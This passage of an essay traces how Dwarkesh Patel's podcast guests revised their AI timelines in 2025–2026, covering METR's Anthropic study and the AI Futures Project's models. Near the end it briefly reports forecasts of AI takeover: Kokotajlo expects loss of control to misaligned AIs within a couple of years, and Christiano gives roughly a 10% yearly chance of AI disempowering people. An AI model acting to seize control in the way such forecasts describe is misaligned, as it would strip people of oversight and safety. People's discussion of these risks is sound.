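Tadepalli also noted that METR had measured progress toward automating AI research and had not addressed whether automated research leads to superintelligence. People with long timelines mostly doubt that last step, often because they expect AI to need data from fields outside AI research. He argued that METR's report gives them no reason to stop doubting it. Patel's argument for the last step therefore depends on the history of general-purpose methods and on his comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-6, and METR's result does not strengthen either one.

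Mowshowitz (2026) criticized the new forecasts on different grounds in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Like Tadepalli, he saw forecasts change after METR's report. He agreed with the direction of the changes but thought people were mostly correcting an earlier failure to listen. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find. He put the chance of an AI that could take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people now treated full superintelligence that year as the default.

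The criticism only partly fits Patel. He says he had been changing his mind since about August, well before METR's report. But Kokotajlo had given him a similar argument in June 2025, and in November Patel mostly added evidence that had emerged since.

### What he kept from 2025

Patel gave up much less of his 2025 case than the change in his forecast might suggest.

| What Patel argued in 2025 | What he wrote or said in 2026 |
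|---|---|
| A model that can't learn on the job can't do a whole job as well as a person | Kept in February and August; in November, GPT-6 still "can't be my video editor" |
| Developers can't teach a model every workplace skill in advance | Kept in June, with the argument about skills that a model can't practise in bulk |
| Slow adoption is a poor excuse for AI's small economic effect | Kept in February |
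| Rivals will soon copy the first company to make progress on continual learning | Reversed in August |
| AIs that learn less well than a child won't find the algorithm for AGI | An open question in June, dropped in November |

The last row accounts for most of the new forecast. In 2025 Patel expected superintelligence only after people had developed continual learning. In November he expected AIs to automate research while they still learned poorly, and then to develop the capabilities they lacked. His continued complaints about his AI video editor were therefore consistent with expecting superintelligence by 2030.

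He saw a reason to change the order in mathematics, where systems that learn poorly had solved a problem that defeated the best human mathematicians. This is an argument by analogy, and the best reason to doubt it is in his own June essay, where he wrote that it wasn't clear AI had made much progress on sample efficiency in training over the previous few years, even though thousands of researchers had been finding and combining promising ideas. If that kind of search has done little for the one ability he considers essential, doing more of it faster may not be enough.

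Patel could reply that nobody had searched on a scale close to that of the AI systems now working on mathematics, and that the June essays list several ideas that have not been properly tested, including self-distillation. Researchers can also measure sample efficiency directly, for instance by counting the hours a model needs to master an unfamiliar game, and AI has recently been very good at problems with a clear score.

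Under his new forecast, Patel also expects AI to be able to do the editor's job by 2030. An AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field would have to match the best video editors, including at learning what a particular host likes. In June 2025, he gave even odds that an AI would manage this by 2032, and in December he thought it might take until 2035.

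## How his guests' own forecasts moved

Like Patel, his guests Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026, and both explained why in writing. Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress than either of them, also shortened his.

Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and his recent forecasts use the group's three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what Patel means by superintelligence.

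Guests who gave more than one dated forecast often changed the milestone along with the date:

| Guest | When | Milestone | Forecast | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | Superintelligence, in a scenario | 2027 | AI takes over coding, then AI research |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 | AI programmers speed up research |
| Kokotajlo | Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 | A new model in which improvements get harder to find |
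| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Faster progress in coding agents |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 | Several methods gave similar dates |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | The same model |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | More likely than not in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |
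| Greenblatt | Start of 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 25% by the start of 2029, 50% by the start of 2033 | Arguments for very fast progress in 2025 |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 15% and 45% by the same dates | No large jump in 2025 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | Better models and his own trials |
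| Greenblatt | August 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Median about 2031 | AI research is easy to check and train on |
| Erdil | April 2025 | AI that does everything a remote worker does | Around 2045 | Jobs involve more than tests measure |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Too little evidence for a software-driven explosion |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic's official view |
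| Amodei | February 2026 | AI as good as a video editor with six months' experience | One to three years, at roughly even odds | AI could study past work instead of learning on the job |

### Kokotajlo's route back to 2027

In June 2025, Kokotajlo expected AI to be better than any human programmer by early 2028. Around the end of that year, his group released a new forecasting model, and his median for an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was late 2029. In about six months, he had pushed back his forecast for the automation of programming by at least a year and a half.

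Kokotajlo reversed most of that by spring. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an Automated Coder to mid-2028. The update relied mainly on METR's time horizon, which is the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. METR had improved its measurements, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

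He also cut the length of the tasks he assumed an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed about 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or a little over six months at his new rate. So roughly a third of the revision came from his opinion of one model, and most of the rest came from measured trends.

Some researchers at AI companies whom Kokotajlo and colleagues respected kept saying that automated AI research would arrive even sooner than the group expected. The group counted this as weak evidence, since many other researchers expected it later.

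In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI Futures Project's own scenario. At that pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than fitting within 2027. By August the group put the pace at about 75%, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

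That month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a forecasting method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work when they use AI. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 at the time and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20. The method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, and he thought it was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

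The group's full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development. Using it, Kokotajlo arrived at a median date of November 2027 for an Automated Coder, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. He was struck that methods based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously picked values that fit their existing views.

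His co-authors used the same model but reached later dates. Brendan Halstead's median for an Automated Coder was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland allowed more for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and thought there was a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would not arrive before October 2070.

### How METR's report changed the model

METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development considerably.

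They calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is a bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which more productive staff don't supply.

The August model had made such a speedup look very unlikely. It simulates many futures, each with different assumptions about variables like how quickly AI improves at research taste (the ability to choose experiments worth running). Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of simulated futures reached a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026.

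Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its assumptions but threw out the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. They would have kept fewer than 40 out of 1,000. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. AI in those futures typically had the research taste of a median human researcher already, and automation soon sped up progress further. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the median moved later, because this removed futures in which the speedup had grown faster.

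Filtering makes sense if the model is basically right and its best guesses were wrong. But a model that gave an outcome less than a 4% chance may have a deeper fault, which would also affect the futures that remain after filtering. The group looked for an explanation and reached no strong conclusion.

It also tried simpler calculations. A simplified version of the full model, which extends the recent trend in research taste in a straight line, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but much of the evidence comes from one company. Karthik Tadepalli's doubts about METR's study also matter here. If extra computing power for experiments caused more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thought, the group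 filtered its futures to match too large a speedup, and its dates are too early.

Lifland moved furthest. In August, his median forecast for an Automated Coder was January 2030. By November, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, more than two years before that date. Kokotajlo went from giving even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 to giving better than even odds of one in 2027.

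### Greenblatt changed direction twice

Greenblatt's three forecasts are the easiest to compare because they share a milestone and a deadline. He put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at 25% at the start of 2025, 15% in August and just under 30% in April 2026.

He explained the reduction in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought it plausible that by August, much more reinforcement learning would produce models that could complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. Progress had been faster than in 2024, with METR's time horizon doubling about every 135 days instead of 185, but there had been no very large jump.

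Greenblatt thought that for full automation by the end of 2028, AI would first need to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by about the start of that year. Its time horizon would have to double every 96 days, but he expected each doubling to take about 170. He thought a system that passed such tests would probably still need more than another year of development before it could do all of a research engineer's job, and some months more before it could do all of AI research.

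He soon estimated, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that the doubling time for 2025 as a whole was about three and a half months. That was much closer to the rate he had thought unlikely than to the one he had expected. Several successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also exceeded his expectations.

He had also run his own trials, writing software to coordinate AI agents and giving them two programming projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. The code was poor and he sometimes had to nudge them to continue, but they could write tests and keep improving the program until it passed. When he gave them a hard AI research problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because they were bad at finding good ideas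 and deciding which to pursue.

Like Patel a year earlier, Greenblatt changed his forecast partly because of his attempts to hand over work to AI agents. His trials were more informative about the automation of AI research, since much of that research is programming and he tested one research problem directly. He also saw what the agents still lacked, and thought their taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities. He called his probabilities unstable and had moved back toward longer timelines in the week before he published them.

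In a Dwarkesh Podcast episode published on 11 August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt said he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. His median for AI that beats all humans at any job was about 2033. He told Patel that he probably expected less than a year between the two milestones, even though these dates are about two years apart.

Both can be true because the two median dates may come from different possible futures. Suppose there are five equally likely futures in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2028, 2030, 2031, 2032 and 2040, and the later milestone arrives in 2029, 2031, 2036, 2033 and 2045. The waits are then 1, 1, 5, 1 and 5 years. The median dates are 2031 and 2033, two years apart, but the median wait is one year.

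### What Kokotajlo and Erdil still dispute

Erdil told Patel in April 2025 that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045. In the joint episode with Kokotajlo on 27 November 2026, Patel said Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. If full automation includes physical work, it is a harder milestone than automating remote work, so Erdil's timeline has shortened by more than five years. He had also left the automation company Mechanize for Google DeepMind.

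Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about a software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion that needs no additional computing power or data from the outside world. Such an explosion might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave it a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years and thought the evidence was too weak to go much higher.

Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate afterwards, probably by a lot. He also expected AI's need for enormous amounts of data, which Patel had long seen as a basic weakness, to disappear relatively quickly. Erdil doubts this last part of the argument, because a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data might hold AIs back even if they do all the research.

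Erdil gives a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029 and a 50% chance to full automation by 2040. These forecasts fit together if he expects either a sudden change soon or a long wait. An explosion would presumably bring full automation soon afterwards, so the 20% counts toward the 50%. That leaves 30 percentage points for 2029 to 2040, or less than three a year, compared with nearly ten a year before 2029. Patel's "this decade or bust" argument in 2025 similarly put a higher yearly chance on the near term than on later years.

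They also differed over what people should do now. Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development. Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially. Current AIs mostly seem nice, and the two disagreed about whether that is a good guide to the way much more powerful ones will treat people. They agreed that a 20% chance of an explosion was high enough to require a serious plan.

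For 2027, Erdil predicted AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. He expects these big changes within about a year, even though his median for full automation is 2040. Learning to play unfamiliar games resembles one of the tests Patel had proposed for automated research.

### Christiano, Amodei and the others

Paul Christiano first appeared on the podcast in 2023 and returned on 16 November 2026 with a forecast of a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Patel asked him how likely AI was to take over or disempower people in the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano put the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much.

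Christiano said the possibility of such a short deadline had been on his mind especially over the previous few weeks, and that within a year a hypothetical future risk had become a severe one. Mowshowitz thought Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. In his November survey of changing forecasts, Mowshowitz also counted Christiano's new predictions among the prominent reactions to METR's report. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, wanted AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they had better security.

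Dario Amodei's dates are harder to compare. In 2023 he told Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that September that the company still held roughly this view. Greenblatt lengthened his forecast during the same months.

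In February 2026, Amodei gave Patel a range of one to three years for AI that could replace an experienced video editor. Amodei's forecasts cover different achievements: holding a good conversation for an hour, doing research at the level of a Nobel Prize winner and editing Patel's videos. They don't show how his date for any one of these changed, or that he always thinks AGI is about two years away.

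Forecasts from a single interview don't show movement. These include Tamay Besiroglu's date of about 2040 for remote work, what Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas said about white-collar work in May 2025, and Andrej Karpathy's estimate of a decade for agents that work like employees. Karpathy thought much better of agents two months later, but that is not a new date.

Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever are less useful for tracking dates, because their disagreements with Patel were mainly about what language models lack. Any of these 2025 statements may no longer reflect the speaker's view, because AI has advanced so quickly in the year since.

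### Measurements, trials and other people's judgement

When guests explained why their forecasts moved, they mostly cited new measurements. Greenblatt lengthened his timelines when the jump he had thought plausible did not come in 2025, and shortened them after several models did better than he expected. Kokotajlo's group named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason for its November 2026 revision. METR's measurements of task length had also influenced forecasts that spring. If METR has made a mistake, several of the best-known forecasts may be wrong in the same direction.

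Personal experience also affected the forecasts, through Greenblatt's trials and Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's surveys of its employees suggested that the excess coding uplift was doubling about every three and a half months, but in August Kokotajlo assumed a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. This is the clearest example of a guest deferring to someone else's judgement, and it made his forecast longer.

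Kokotajlo's group did not include a conversation with Patel among the reasons it listed in April 2026, and Greenblatt did not give one as a main reason for either of his changes. Patel, however, wrote in his introduction to the August episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" for several years of progress in a single year.

Patel shortened his timelines later than Greenblatt and Kokotajlo did. Greenblatt mostly shortened his in February 2026 and Kokotajlo had done so by early April, while Patel dated his own change to the three months before his November essay. The three had lengthened their timelines closer together in 2025. Kokotajlo had already moved his median to 2028 when Patel published his June essay, and Greenblatt lengthened his forecast in August.

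By the end of November 2026, several of Patel's guests had given forecasts for roughly the same thing, AI that is better than human experts at nearly everything. Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Christiano gave it a 1 in 3 chance over a slightly shorter period, which is near the bottom of that range. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing such AI before 2029 at above 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. Patel expected such AI by 2030, which put him closer to Kokotajlo than to Erdil. Greenblatt's median was later, about 2033, but he gave it three months before METR published its report.
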